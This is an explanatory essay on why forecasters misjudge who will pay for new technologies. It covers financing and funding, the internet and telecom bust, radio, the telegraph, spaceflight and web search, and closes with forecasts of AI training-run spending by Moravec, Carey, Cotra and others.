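# Why forecasters misjudge who will pay for transformative technology

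## What does it mean to pay for a new technology?

Railways, telegraph lines, power grids and the internet all cost a great deal of money before they earned much. Forecasts made at the time about how fast they would spread and what they would change rested on an assumption, often unstated, about who would pay. Forecasters got that assumption wrong often enough that it deserves its own study. It matters again for artificial intelligence. Five large US companies made about $380 billion in capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings and chips) in 2025, and that figure should roughly double in 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

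A payer is anyone who bears part of a technology's cost. Infrastructure planners already distinguish two kinds of payer, those who provide financing and those who provide funding. The World Bank's *Insufficient Funds*, part of a guide to public-private partnerships, defines "financing" as the money a project needs at the outset, mostly for construction, and "funding" as the money that later repays the lenders and shareholders who provided the financing. The Institute for Government's *Funding infrastructure* gives the example of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England. Foreign investors are paying to build it, and energy consumers will pay for it through charges on their bills.

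Private investors avoid projects that offer no adequate return, so what looks like a shortage of financing is often a shortage of funding, the money that eventually repays them. The Institute for Government argues that this is true of Britain, where plenty of private investors want to put money into infrastructure but cannot see how they will get it back. A forecast that investors will pay for a technology is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies who will repay them.

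The list of payers also includes patrons, who fund early research before anyone can promise a return, and whoever bears the loss if customers never come. The person who bears the loss may not be the one who put up the money.

### The four payers of the internet

The internet's first patron was the US Department of Defense, through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, worried that ARPA's contractors were each buying expensive computers that they could have shared, and proposed a network that would let users at one site work on a machine at another. The history in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) has the obvious commercial sponsors staying away. IBM and Control Data chose not to bid for the contract to build the network. AT&T, which dominated the telephone system, largely ignored ARPA's work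 through the 1970s. Taylor recalled that in 1967 some engineers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, flatly denied that packet switching would work. (Packet switching cuts a message into small units, each with its own address, and routes them separately. The internet still runs on it.)

ARPA would pay for experiments but not for a working service, so the main funder had to change. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian research funder, took over. It gave regional networks seed money to connect to its own network, expecting private firms to assume the running costs once enough users had joined. This forecast about who would pay came true. In 1991 a consortium that included IBM, which had passed up the original contract, added a privately owned backbone for commercial traffic, and the last restrictions on commercial use ended in April 1995.

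From then on, the money came from the shareholders and lenders of telecommunications companies. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and judge that market forecasts in the period were highly inaccurate. Long-distance carriers raised their capital spending by 29% a year between 1996 and 2001. Noam (2006) cites this figure in *Fundamental instability*, an essay on why the industry had become so volatile.

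Customers, the third payer, benefited from this. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of high-speed home connections in the United States rose from 2 million to 74 million and mobile phone use tripled, while the country's total telecom bill fell by 22% after inflation. Fortune's *Telecom investors the 21st century's biggest chumps* (2011) attributes this to digital technology, fierce competition and investors willing to build networks at an economic loss, meaning a return below what their money could have earned elsewhere. So customers' payments sustained the networks but did not fully compensate the investors who had built them.

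The losses fell partly on those same investors, but also on other people. In a 2002 speech, *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, counted nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion in lost market value. Noam gives lower figures for the US industry in 2001 and 2002, with more than 180,000 jobs and over $1 trillion lost. On either count, the build-out harmed many people who had not financed any of it. Even among investors, those who financed the network were not always those who lost money. An investor could finance it by buying newly issued shares in a carrier, then sell them before the crash and lose nothing. Whoever bought those shares at the peak took the loss without having put any new money into the network.

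Sometimes the loss passes to taxpayers. Between 1989 and 1994 Mexico awarded more than 50 concessions for private toll roads, which the builders financed largely with floating-rate loans from local banks. Traffic fell short of the forecasts and interest rates rose. In 1997 the government took over 25 of the concessions and assumed $7.7 billion of their debt. The World Bank lists such rescues as an implicit liability because governments come under pressure to save a distressed project, whatever the contract requires, to keep the service running.

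### How the money is raised

Equity is money a company raises by selling shares in itself. The company never has to pay it back, and in exchange the shareholders own whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. New shares dilute the existing owners, which is one reason *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) treats them as a costly way to pay for slow, asset-heavy projects.

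A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces, with set interest and a repayment date. It lets a company spread the cost of a building or a cable over the years it will use the asset.

Private credit has no universal definition, but it generally means loans that a borrower negotiates directly with a small group of lenders, according to the New York Fed's *NBFIs in Focus* (2025). The lenders are mostly specialised funds rather than banks, and they usually hold the loans until they fall due. This lending can be hard for outsiders to see because some of it goes to separate legal vehicles and stays largely off the balance sheet of the company that benefits. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "shadow borrowing".

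In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer or invests in it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. A supplier can get a similar effect with a promise. In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy data-centre capacity left unsold by its customer CoreWeave through early 2032. Chicago Booth describes this as Nvidia underwriting the resale value of its own hardware, which made lenders willing to accept the chips as collateral.

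Public subsidy covers grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and guarantees. The US CHIPS and Science Act, for example, currently subsidizes domestic semiconductor manufacturing. A guarantee can look free when a government signs it but cost taxpayers money later. In the 1990s the South Korean government guaranteed a private road from Seoul to the new airport at Incheon 90% of its forecast revenue for 20 years. Fewer people drove on the road than expected, revenue came in at less than half the forecast, and taxpayers have had to cover tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the World Bank.

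In the AI examples, compute means both the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres and rents computing power to others, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google is also a frontier lab.

### Who collects first

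These instruments differ most when a company fails. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, gives the order in which investors collect:

1. secured bondholders, who have a claim on particular assets
2. unsecured bondholders
3. holders of subordinated debt, who agreed in advance to wait behind other lenders
4. preferred shareholders
5. common shareholders

Suppliers and employees with unpaid bills or wages are also creditors and are paid before common shareholders, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Under Chapter 7 of US bankruptcy law, a trustee sells the company's assets and uses the money to pay as much of the debt as it will cover. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts. Shareholders rarely gain from Chapter 11 because the reorganisation plan usually cancels the old shares and gives new ones to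 the creditors, so lenders become owners of the company.

Private credit's place in this order depends on the contract. Aldasoro and colleagues found that 46% of private-credit loans to AI-related companies were backed by collateral, about the same share as in other sectors. In vendor financing, a supplier whose customer fails loses part of its loan and its future sales at the same time. If the supplier took shares instead of lending, it is paid last.

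### A network that fails and keeps running

Suppose a company builds a data network for $100 million. It borrows $60 million at 8% interest and raises $40 million by selling shares. Under its plan, the company must earn $10 million a year after running costs. Of that, $4.8 million pays the interest and $5.2 million goes to the shareholders, a 13% return on their $40 million.

Customers sign up, but too few or at lower prices, and the network earns 4 a year, which does not cover the interest. The company goes bankrupt, and the best offer for the network is 30. Lenders rank ahead of shareholders, so they get the whole 30, half of what they lent, and the shareholders get nothing. The buyer has the same cables and customers and earns the same 4 a year, but on an outlay of 30. That is about 13% a year, the return the original shareholders hoped for.

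Nothing physical has changed. Of the original 100, the shareholders have lost 40 and the lenders 30, and at the remaining 30 the network is a decent investment. Infrastructure can outlive its funders in this way because the 4 is what remains after running costs, so any owner would rather operate the cables than scrap them. Networks tend to be like this. Noam's account of telecom centres on very high fixed costs and very low marginal costs, meaning that most of the expense is in building the line and very little is in carrying one more call.

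The cheap sale also hurts companies that did not fail. A new owner who accepts a 10% return needs only 3 a year from the network, and so can cut prices until earnings fall by a quarter. A rival that still owes debt on the full construction cost may be unable to match those prices.

The price also depends heavily on how long the asset lasts, which the calculation above ignores by treating the 4 a year as permanent. A buyer who insists on the same 13.3% return would pay about 28 for cables with 20 years of earnings left, close to the original figure. For equipment with five years left, that buyer would pay only about 14, and the lenders would recover less than a quarter of their money. Faster AI chips displace older ones every two or three years, according to Chicago Booth, and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. A data centre's building and power connection may go on earning for a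 long time, as the cables do, but its chips probably will not.

Global Crossing, a fibre-optic carrier that filed for Chapter 11 at the start of 2002, is a real and harsher version. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates from the company's regulatory filings that its network cost nearly $4 billion to build. Its debts were $12.4 billion. In August 2002 two Asian companies agreed to invest $250 million, a third of their first offer, for 61.5% of the reorganised business, as CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reported. That price values all the new shares at about $407 million, or a tenth of the construction cost. Under the terms in CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million*, lenders and other creditors were to receive $300 million in cash, $200 million in notes and the other 38.5% of the shares, which together come to roughly five cents for each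 dollar of debt. The old shareholders received nothing. One of the two buyers, ST Telemedia of Singapore, later took the whole stake, and the carrier still had 75,000 customers when the FCC approved the purchase.

The network in the example was an overbuild, meaning capacity that cannot earn back its cost at the prices customers will pay during the asset's life. It would have taken in 80 over 20 years against a cost of 100. Real overbuilds can be more severe. After the telecom boom, some carriers had more than 90% of their fibre unused, according to Noam. A bubble is a period when asset prices or investment run far above what later earnings justify. Economists dispute the definition, and some doubt that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Overbuilds and bubbles often occur together, but not always, since share prices can soar and collapse in an industry that builds very little.

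A forecaster can name the wrong payer, as anyone would have done who looked at the telephone system in 1967 and expected its owner to pay for computer networking. A forecaster can also name the right payer but misjudge how much that payer will spend. The builders of the imaginary network made this second mistake when they counted on 10 a year from customers and got 4.

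## Who was expected to pay for the telegraph, radio, spaceflight and web search?

American radio had an audience before anyone had worked out who would pay for the programmes. More than 500 stations were broadcasting by the end of 1922, and most carried no advertising. White, in *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)*, describes singers who performed for nothing because the invention excited them, and owners who ran a station to promote another business. As early as 1898, a London weekly, *The Electrician*, had asked who would pay for "shouting to the world" if non-subscribers could listen for free.

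Herbert Hoover, who licensed radio stations as US Secretary of Commerce, told his yearly radio conference in 1924 that American broadcasting cost $10 million a year and had "no substantial income" to set against it (opening address, in Department of Commerce, *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio*, 1924). Of about 530 stations, companies that made or sold radio equipment owned 196. Shops and publishers owned 80, schools and colleges 85, and churches 35.

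Hoover doubted that radio could rely on either advertisers or listeners for money. In February 1922 he told his first conference that it was inconceivable to let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter", a speech he quoted decades later in *Radio Gets A Policeman*. In October 1924 he said that direct advertising would be the quickest way to kill broadcasting, and that he did not believe there was "any practical method of payment from the listeners". He left open how far stations could use indirect advertising, saying that only experience with listeners could settle it. He suggested that stations share the cost of national programmes through a cooperative, as newspapers did with their press associations.

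### The rival proposals

The companies that made receivers had the most obvious reason to pay for broadcasting, since nobody would buy a radio with nothing to hear on it. At the 1922 conference, L. R. Klum of Westinghouse said his company had started broadcasting to increase sales. Hoover asked whether sales would reach a saturation point. Radio Broadcast (1922), a leading magazine for listeners, reported that Klum doubted it, saying that cars had no saturation point and that his company expected its steadily rising sales not to drop as long as the quality of broadcasting held up.

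This plan is weak because a customer buys a receiver once but expects programmes for as long as it works. Kaempffert (1922), in *Who Will Pay for Broadcasting?*, asked whether a manufacturer who had sold all the sets his territory could absorb would keep spending $2,000 to $10,000 a month to entertain his old customers and his competitors'. About twenty manufacturers had offered to share the cost through a levy on themselves. Others in the industry suspected that the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the largest seller of sets, would end up controlling the stations.

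David Sarnoff, an RCA executive, thought the problem was the number of stations. In 1922 he argued that RCA could pay the full cost of broadcasting out of its sales if one, two or three powerful transmitters could cover the country. Small stations protested that this too would be a monopoly. By 1925 RCA and its partners, General Electric and Westinghouse, were losing so much on broadcasting that they set up a committee to ask whether they could continue without selling advertising. According to White, the committee concluded that "there is no way".

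Some people hoped that philanthropists would endow radio. The first issue of Radio Broadcast argued that a powerful station would cost less than a reasonable-sized library, and Kaempffert imagined a philanthropist like Andrew Carnegie paying theatres to let their plays be broadcast. No such philanthropist endowed a national service.

Others thought listeners would give voluntarily. In 1919 Hugo Gernsback, a magazine publisher, declared that asking for payment in advance was "the only practical solution" for broadcasting opera, and he expected the scheme to be in use nationwide very soon. In February 1924, a group of rich New Yorkers, including Clarence Mackay and Felix Warburg, set up the Radio Music Fund to hire leading musicians with listeners' donations. They chose WEAF, a New York station owned by the telephone company AT&T, to broadcast the concerts and a bank to hold the money. TIME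 asked whether Americans would pay for concerts without being forced to.

The fund was not a clean test of the question. WEAF already sold airtime, and one critic called the fund a clever way for AT&T to have the public pay for the artists who surrounded its advertising. Managers of other stations asked how they would benefit. The committee gave up, and the contributors got their money back. *Commercial Broadcasting Pioneer* (Banning, 1946) calls the plan fundamentally unsound and blames jealous rivals and poor reporting for the bad publicity. Banning was AT&T's publicity manager at the time of the fund, so his view of the rivals should carry somewhat less weight.

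Radio's best chance of public funding came early. In March 1921 Robert Howell, an Omaha businessman, proposed that the Post Office add voice transmitters to its air mail radio stations and broadcast news and entertainment from them. Will Hays, the incoming Postmaster General, liked the idea and planned a "radio newspaper", but he resigned early in 1922 and his successors dropped the plan. By then private stations were opening across the country at no cost to the taxpayer, which removed much of the argument for public funding. Kaempffert thought a federal subsidy would never come in a country with no national theatre or opera, but Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967.

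Another option was to require listeners to pay instead of relying on voluntary contributions. In June 1922, the radio columnist Jack Binns suggested that stations scramble their signals and that listeners put coins in the receiver to unscramble them. Gernsback promptly forecast that hotels and railway stations would soon have such sets. Radio did not adopt this approach, but pay television later did.

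### AT&T rents out a transmitter

AT&T, which decades later would pass up computer networking, made the bet on how to fund radio that worked. In February 1922 it announced "toll broadcasting", in which it would build a station and charge people to broadcast on it, much as it charged them to use a telephone line. AT&T did not invent the practice, since a Jersey City amateur had reportedly rented his transmitter to a newspaper in 1920. A Massachusetts station also broadcast a programme sponsored by a car company in April 1922. But AT&T had the money, the long-distance wires and, it believed, the patents to build a national business.

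The business started badly. The station opened in July 1922 as WBAY, then moved the next month to WEAF's transmitter and took that name. Fifteen minutes of evening airtime cost $50. Nearly 100 applicants had asked about using the station, yet a month went by before anyone bought time. Salesmen found that the low price made customers think broadcasting could not be worth much. On 28 August the Queensboro Corporation became the first buyer, paying to talk about its apartment houses in Jackson Heights, New York. After two months the station had sold three hours of airtime for $550.

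AT&T had correctly identified who would pay for radio but misunderstood what they would buy. It had assumed that customers would supply their own programmes, as telephone callers supply their own conversation. Banning admits that this looks naive in retrospect. Advertisers wanted an audience, so AT&T had to put on entertainment itself to attract one.

The advertising trade was no more eager. *Printers' Ink*, its main journal, warned in April 1922 that a family circle was not a public place and that advertising had no business there uninvited. That same month, The Radio Dealer's *Air Advertising Can't Be Sold Now* (1922) predicted that people would eventually advertise on the air, but said that listeners did not want it yet. WEAF's first two months suggest that this was a fair reading of the market.

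AT&T changed the economics of broadcasting by linking stations by telephone line, so that one programme could reach many cities. Weekly sponsored shows began on its network in October 1924. By the end of 1925 the network had seventeen stations, in areas containing more than 60% of the country's receivers, and gross revenue of about $750,000 a year. AT&T had also dropped its claim to a monopoly on selling airtime and let other stations sell it once they had paid for a patent licence. In July 1926 it agreed to sell WEAF to RCA for $1 million. RCA had expected sales of receivers to pay for broadcasting, but WEAF had shown that sales of airtime could pay for it instead.

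### The $500 answer

Between WEAF's poor start and its success, Radio Broadcast held a competition to try to settle who should pay for broadcasting. In May 1924 the magazine offered $500 for the most workable plan in no more than 1,500 words, and more than 800 entries arrived. The winning essay, by H. D. Kellogg Jr of Haverford, Pennsylvania, appeared the following March and is reprinted with the rules in Radio Broadcast's *Who Is to Pay for Broadcasting and How?* (1924).

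Kellogg believed that whoever enjoys a programme should be made to pay for it, as at a theatre box office. To measure use, he proposed taxing the parts that wore out. The more powerful receivers ran on vacuum tubes, which failed after a certain amount of listening, and better sets had more of them. A tax on tubes would therefore fall hardest on people who had expensive sets and used them a lot. Cheap sets used a crystal instead, which was a poorer guide to use, but he could find nothing better.

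The rates were $2 a tube and 50 cents a crystal. With 4 million tube sets averaging two tubes each, and 6 million crystal sets, the tax would raise $16 million plus $3 million. Kellogg allowed $1 million for collection, which left $18 million for the stations, well above Hoover's estimate of what all American broadcasting then cost. A federal bureau would spend the money on 25 or 50 powerful stations. That comes to $720,000 or $360,000 each. (The printed essay gives the second figure as $450,000, an error that the judges apparently missed.)

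His count of receivers was a bigger problem. About 2.75 million American households had a radio in 1925, according to Census Bureau statistics, so the tax would probably have raised only a fraction of what he promised. His plan for collecting the tax was well thought out, though. A few companies controlled the patents on tubes, so the government could have collected the money at the factory through a stamp, with little evasion.

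The plan failed for political reasons, and nobody with the power to adopt it took it up. The editors printed their objections beside it, saying that a federal bureau went against the whole trend of radio and that the public would resist anything resembling censorship. Kellogg had weakened his case by listing, among the advantages, the government's ability "to crystallize and direct public opinion and thought".

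Eighteen months later the magazine had changed its mind. In an introduction to *How Much It Costs to Broadcast* (Lescarboura, 1926), its editor called the winning plan impractical because listeners felt they had paid in full when they bought the set. Meanwhile, broadcasters had realised they could sell their audience to advertisers. An evening hour cost $600 on WEAF and $4,080 on the whole seventeen-station network. Stations still restrained the advertising, letting a sponsor attach its name to an orchestra but not quote a price. Sponsored features reportedly filled 80% of the schedule at typical leading stations.

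That figure describes only the top of the industry. Banning counts nearly 100 stations selling airtime at the end of 1925, fewer than one in five of the 562 active stations. Some large stations, including RCA's WJZ, carried sponsored programmes but did not charge for the airtime. The stations that most people listened to had adopted sponsorship, but owners were still funding the rest.

In *Radio for Everybody*, Lescarboura (1922) reasoned that once most people had a receiver, manufacturers would stop paying for free programmes. Stations would then charge department stores, magazine editors and political candidates to give occasional talks, and the fees would pay for the music and news. "It must come to that, sooner or later", he wrote. He correctly predicted who would pay and why, four years early, but he was wrong about the form, because sponsored music turned out to work better than talks.

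He held a minority view. In *Selling Radio*, Smulyan (1994) found that before the networks arrived, advertising drew the loudest protests of any option and had the fewest supporters. She rejects the idea that it was bound to win. Networks needed a wealthy payer because they had to rent expensive telephone lines. NBC, the network that RCA and its partners set up in 1926, then campaigned to persuade reluctant advertisers to pay.

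### Britain used the same technology and chose another payer

British listeners paid for their programmes directly. From late 1922, anyone with a receiver needed a Post Office licence, which cost ten shillings a year. Half the fee went to the British Broadcasting Company, which the wireless manufacturers had formed. In its first years the company also took a royalty on each set sold, similar to Kellogg's tax. It became a public corporation, the BBC, in 1927 and kept the licence fee.

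The method of payment that Hoover called impractical in 1924 was already working in Britain, with the same kinds of transmitters and sets. The two countries differed in their laws and in people's attitudes to the state. Britain already required a licence for wireless equipment, including receivers, while the American law of 1912 licensed only transmitters. Hoover later wrote that he had opposed the British system because he thought free speech was safer in private hands, and that advertising was then obviously the only possible way to pay for radio, although this had not been obvious to him in 1922.

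### The telegraph: Congress pays once

In March 1843 Congress voted Samuel Morse $30,000 to build the first American telegraph line, an experimental one between Washington and Baltimore, which he opened in May 1844. Morse expected the government to own the telegraph permanently and offered to sell it his patent rights.

The Post Office ran the line from 1845 but had few customers. In his annual report that year, Postmaster General Cave Johnson doubted that the telegraph's revenue could cover its costs at any rate of postage. He still urged Congress to keep control of it because he thought such a powerful instrument was unsafe in private hands, but Congress declined to buy it.

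Amos Kendall, a former Postmaster General who had become Morse's business agent, guessed better. He raised private money and licensed the patent to companies that built lines from city to city. Dozens of firms competed, merged or failed. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals, which gave it a near-monopoly of the national system. Johnson had misjudged who would pay, but his worry about private control now looked more reasonable. Congress had also offered public money, promising in an 1860 act up to $40,000 a year for ten years to whoever built a line to the Pacific. Britain again chose differently, and in 1870 its Post Office took over the private telegraph companies.

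### Spaceflight changes hands twice

Novelists who wrote about trips to the Moon usually imagined them as privately funded. In Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), a Baltimore gun club funds its giant cannon by public subscription in many countries. In Robert Heinlein's *The Man Who Sold the Moon* (1950), the businessman Delos Harriman raises the money by selling every right and promise he can think of.

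Forecasters who expected private money to pay for spaceflight were extrapolating from how it was funded at the time. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, worked on modest grants from the Smithsonian Institution and, from 1930, on much larger ones from the Guggenheim family. In *The Long Space Age* (2017), Alexander MacDonald, an economist who has worked at NASA, traces private funding back further. He counts the great American observatories of the nineteenth century as early space exploration, and rich donors such as James Lick of California paid for many of them. In his account, the decades when the state dominated spaceflight were a departure from the American norm.

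The Cold War gave governments a reason to pay for spaceflight that no private patron had. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and at the peak in 1966 NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget. Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer then working for the US Army, had proposed a $4 billion space station in *Collier's* magazine in 1952. He compared its price with that of the atomic bomb and with military orders, so he almost certainly expected the government to pay.

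Private companies returned to spaceflight in the 2000s. Elon Musk put his own fortune into SpaceX from 2002. In December 2008, when the company was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Private investors supplied much of the financing, and taxpayers, as customers through NASA, supplied much of the funding. Heinlein was wrong about who would pay in 1969, but his Harriman resembles the industry forty years later, so whether a forecast of the payer counts as correct can depend on when it is checked.

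### Web search: a warning that people remember as a forecast

Sergey Brin and Larry Page were graduate students at Stanford when they described the prototype of Google in a 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their main patron was the National Science Foundation, which had also provided seed money for the internet's regional networks. NASA and the defence research agency DARPA helped fund the project.

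In an appendix to their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They gave the example of a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype, where the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They suggested that a search engine funded by phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine in the academic realm.

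Brin and Page noted in their paper that advertising was already the main business model of commercial search engines, and they warned about what it would do to the results. They did not say that advertisers would refuse to pay. The paper appears in collections of ironic predictions because Google began selling advertisements beside its results in 2000, and nearly all its revenue came from them by the time it went public in 2004. Events did go against their hope for an academic alternative. Bill Gross saw most clearly how search would make money. In 1998 his search engine, GoTo.com, began to auction places in its results to advertisers, who paid only when someone clicked. Google later adopted a version of this auction, but labelled the advertisements and kept them apart from the ordinary results.

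### The forecasts that nobody collects

Memorable errors are over-represented in any list of failed predictions. Gernsback's coin-operated radio is fun to retell, but hardly anyone repeats Lescarboura's forecast that advertisers would pay, because it sounds like common sense today. Histories probably omit other people who made the same correct guess in 1922.

Selection can also work the other way, favouring people who have a publicity department. RCA and NBC promoted Sarnoff as a prophet based on a 1915 memo that foresaw a "radio music box" in the home. Smulyan points out that this reputation depended on people remembering his good guesses and forgetting his mistakes, such as the plan for a few giant stations funded by receiver sales. He also had the power to make some of his predictions come true.

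Cases like these can show that well-informed people misjudged who would pay, and give some idea of how. Calculating how often they were wrong would require all the forecasts made at one time, including the correct ones. The 1924 contest comes closest, because more than 800 people answered the same question before the answer was known. But Radio Broadcast had asked them for a workable plan, so a contestant could have argued for a tax while privately expecting advertisers to pay.

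## Who did AI forecasters expect to pay, and how much?

AI forecasters left a clearer record than the radio pioneers did, because several of them wrote down a sum of money and a date. An AI model acquires its skills in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model to fit a very large set of examples. Since about 2012, developers have improved models largely by making training runs bigger, so anyone predicting how capable AI will be in ten years has to guess how big a run somebody will pay for. Forecasters call this guess "willingness to spend", the most they think any funder would pay for one run or project.

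Published guesses since 1998 range from $1,000 for one machine to $1 trillion for one computer cluster, so they are not all estimates of quite the same thing.

### Moravec and the thousand-dollar brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that a vision program needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match a retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put human-level performance at 100 million MIPS.

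The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec thought their successors would pass his threshold within about ten years, but he still predicted human-like machines only in the 2020s because he did not believe anyone would pay to use a supercomputer that way. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available cheaply and physicists had problems that only supercomputers could solve. Human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he estimated meant about $1,000 for the "brain". His assumption about the buyer therefore added ten years or more to his forecast.

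The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on this in an exchange published as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on poor equipment, since a typical AI researcher's computer in 1990 was no faster than the best ones of 1960. In that case, Hanson asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec replied that AI had never had the money. Pooling the few millions that the field had spent on computers over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, and most of those in existence were designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have multiplied their computing power by 100, a lead of about seven years, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that this was still a good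 trade on Moravec's own logic. (A tenth of the money for a hundredth of the people leaves each survivor with ten times as much.)

Moravec then sketched a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing power halves every year. A thousand researchers, who cost $200 million a year with their workstations, have to wait until year 20 for machines with 100 million MIPS, because a millionfold improvement takes twenty doublings. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have the hardware in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Even if they did, he thought the public might wait several more years for the results, because few jobs would be worth the $10 million a year that one such AI would cost.

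That last step treats an AI as one worker with one employer, but Moravec himself expected the results of training to be shared among many machines. Large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, would do the learning once and then copy the result into huge numbers of cheaper machines. A developer who can do that has no reason to compare the cost of training with one person's wage. If a training run costs $500 million and ten million customers use the result, it costs $50 per customer. Moravec allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, but he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat.

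### How long could the money last?

By 2018, someone was clearly paying for much larger training runs. In the blog post *AI and Compute*, OpenAI calculated that year that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly elevenfold a year. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI was close. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) instead asked when the money to sustain this growth would run out.

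He began with the largest experiment up to then, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and put its cost at about $10 million, including the trial runs before the final one. The cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a little more slowly than the computing power they used, because chips were getting cheaper. He took $20 billion as the most a private company could spend on one experiment, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He took $200 billion as the limit for a government, which was 1% of US output and about the share the Manhattan Project reached at its peak.

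Getting from $10 million to $20 billion means multiplying by 2,000, which is 3.3 factors of ten. At Carey's rates a private company hits its ceiling after 3.7 to 4.6 years, some time between spring 2022 and early 2023. The government ceiling is one more factor of ten away, in 2023 or 2024. (His footnotes contain a slip. He worked out that computing power grew tenfold every 0.97 years, then used 0.97 as though it were the number of factors of ten in a year. Correcting this shortens the private estimate to between 3.5 and 4.2 years, which does not hurt his argument.)

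Carey calculated a limit and did not predict that anyone would spend $20 billion. He warned that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped. But he thought the limit was close enough to contradict OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had just told a congressional committee that he expected the growth to continue for another five years.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post he revised in 2019, Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If computing power had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was also harder to sustain. His default reading was that progress would slow fairly soon and the results by then would be disappointing.

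*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, priced the trend in training compute at the rates Google charged to rent its AI chips. It measured training in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, and it cost about $450. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, or $1.65 million at full efficiency. On the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would need more than a million, at over $450 million.

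If the trend continued, the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022. It would match the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and pass a year of Apollo spending, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024. In June 2026 it would cost more than the entire output of the United States. Even if chips improved so that a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already.

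*Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in the computing power behind frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. That is less than half the annual rate of the 2012–2018 trend. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing power that the earlier trend predicted for its release date.

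Fivefold growth a year is still very fast, and over the six years it comes to a factor of about 10,000. Lohn and Musser did expect computing power to keep growing, but they advised policymakers to concentrate on talented researchers rather than on outspending rivals on computing power. They thought scale would soon matter less, but developers kept scaling up for years.

### A billion dollars or thirty-five million?

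To estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a figure for how much someone would be willing to spend on it. Her 2020 report compared the computing power such a system might need with how much somebody could afford in each future year. Two years later, participants in a forecasting tournament answered some of the same questions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their answers with Cotra's.

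Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She expected companies such as Google to pay for it because they had the cash, and she thought several were excited enough about the technology to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. She also suspected that nobody outside the companies had heard of the largest runs.

She based her estimates for later years on how much those companies could raise. They held $50–100 billion in cash, their shares were worth about ten times as much, and she thought they could borrow up to half the value of their shares. A company might therefore find hundreds of billions of dollars for a whole project by 2040. The final run would take between a tenth and a half of the total, so she estimated $100 billion for it. She expected the cost to level off eventually at 1% of the largest country's output,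 a limit she took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median answer was $35 million. They argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that large technology companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of training text would keep models small. Some suspected that companies had been spending partly for status. One team cited a post on AI Impacts, the website that had published Carey's calculation, as evidence that the trend could not last. Forecasters who gave higher figures pointed to rich competitors, or to a large national or international project.

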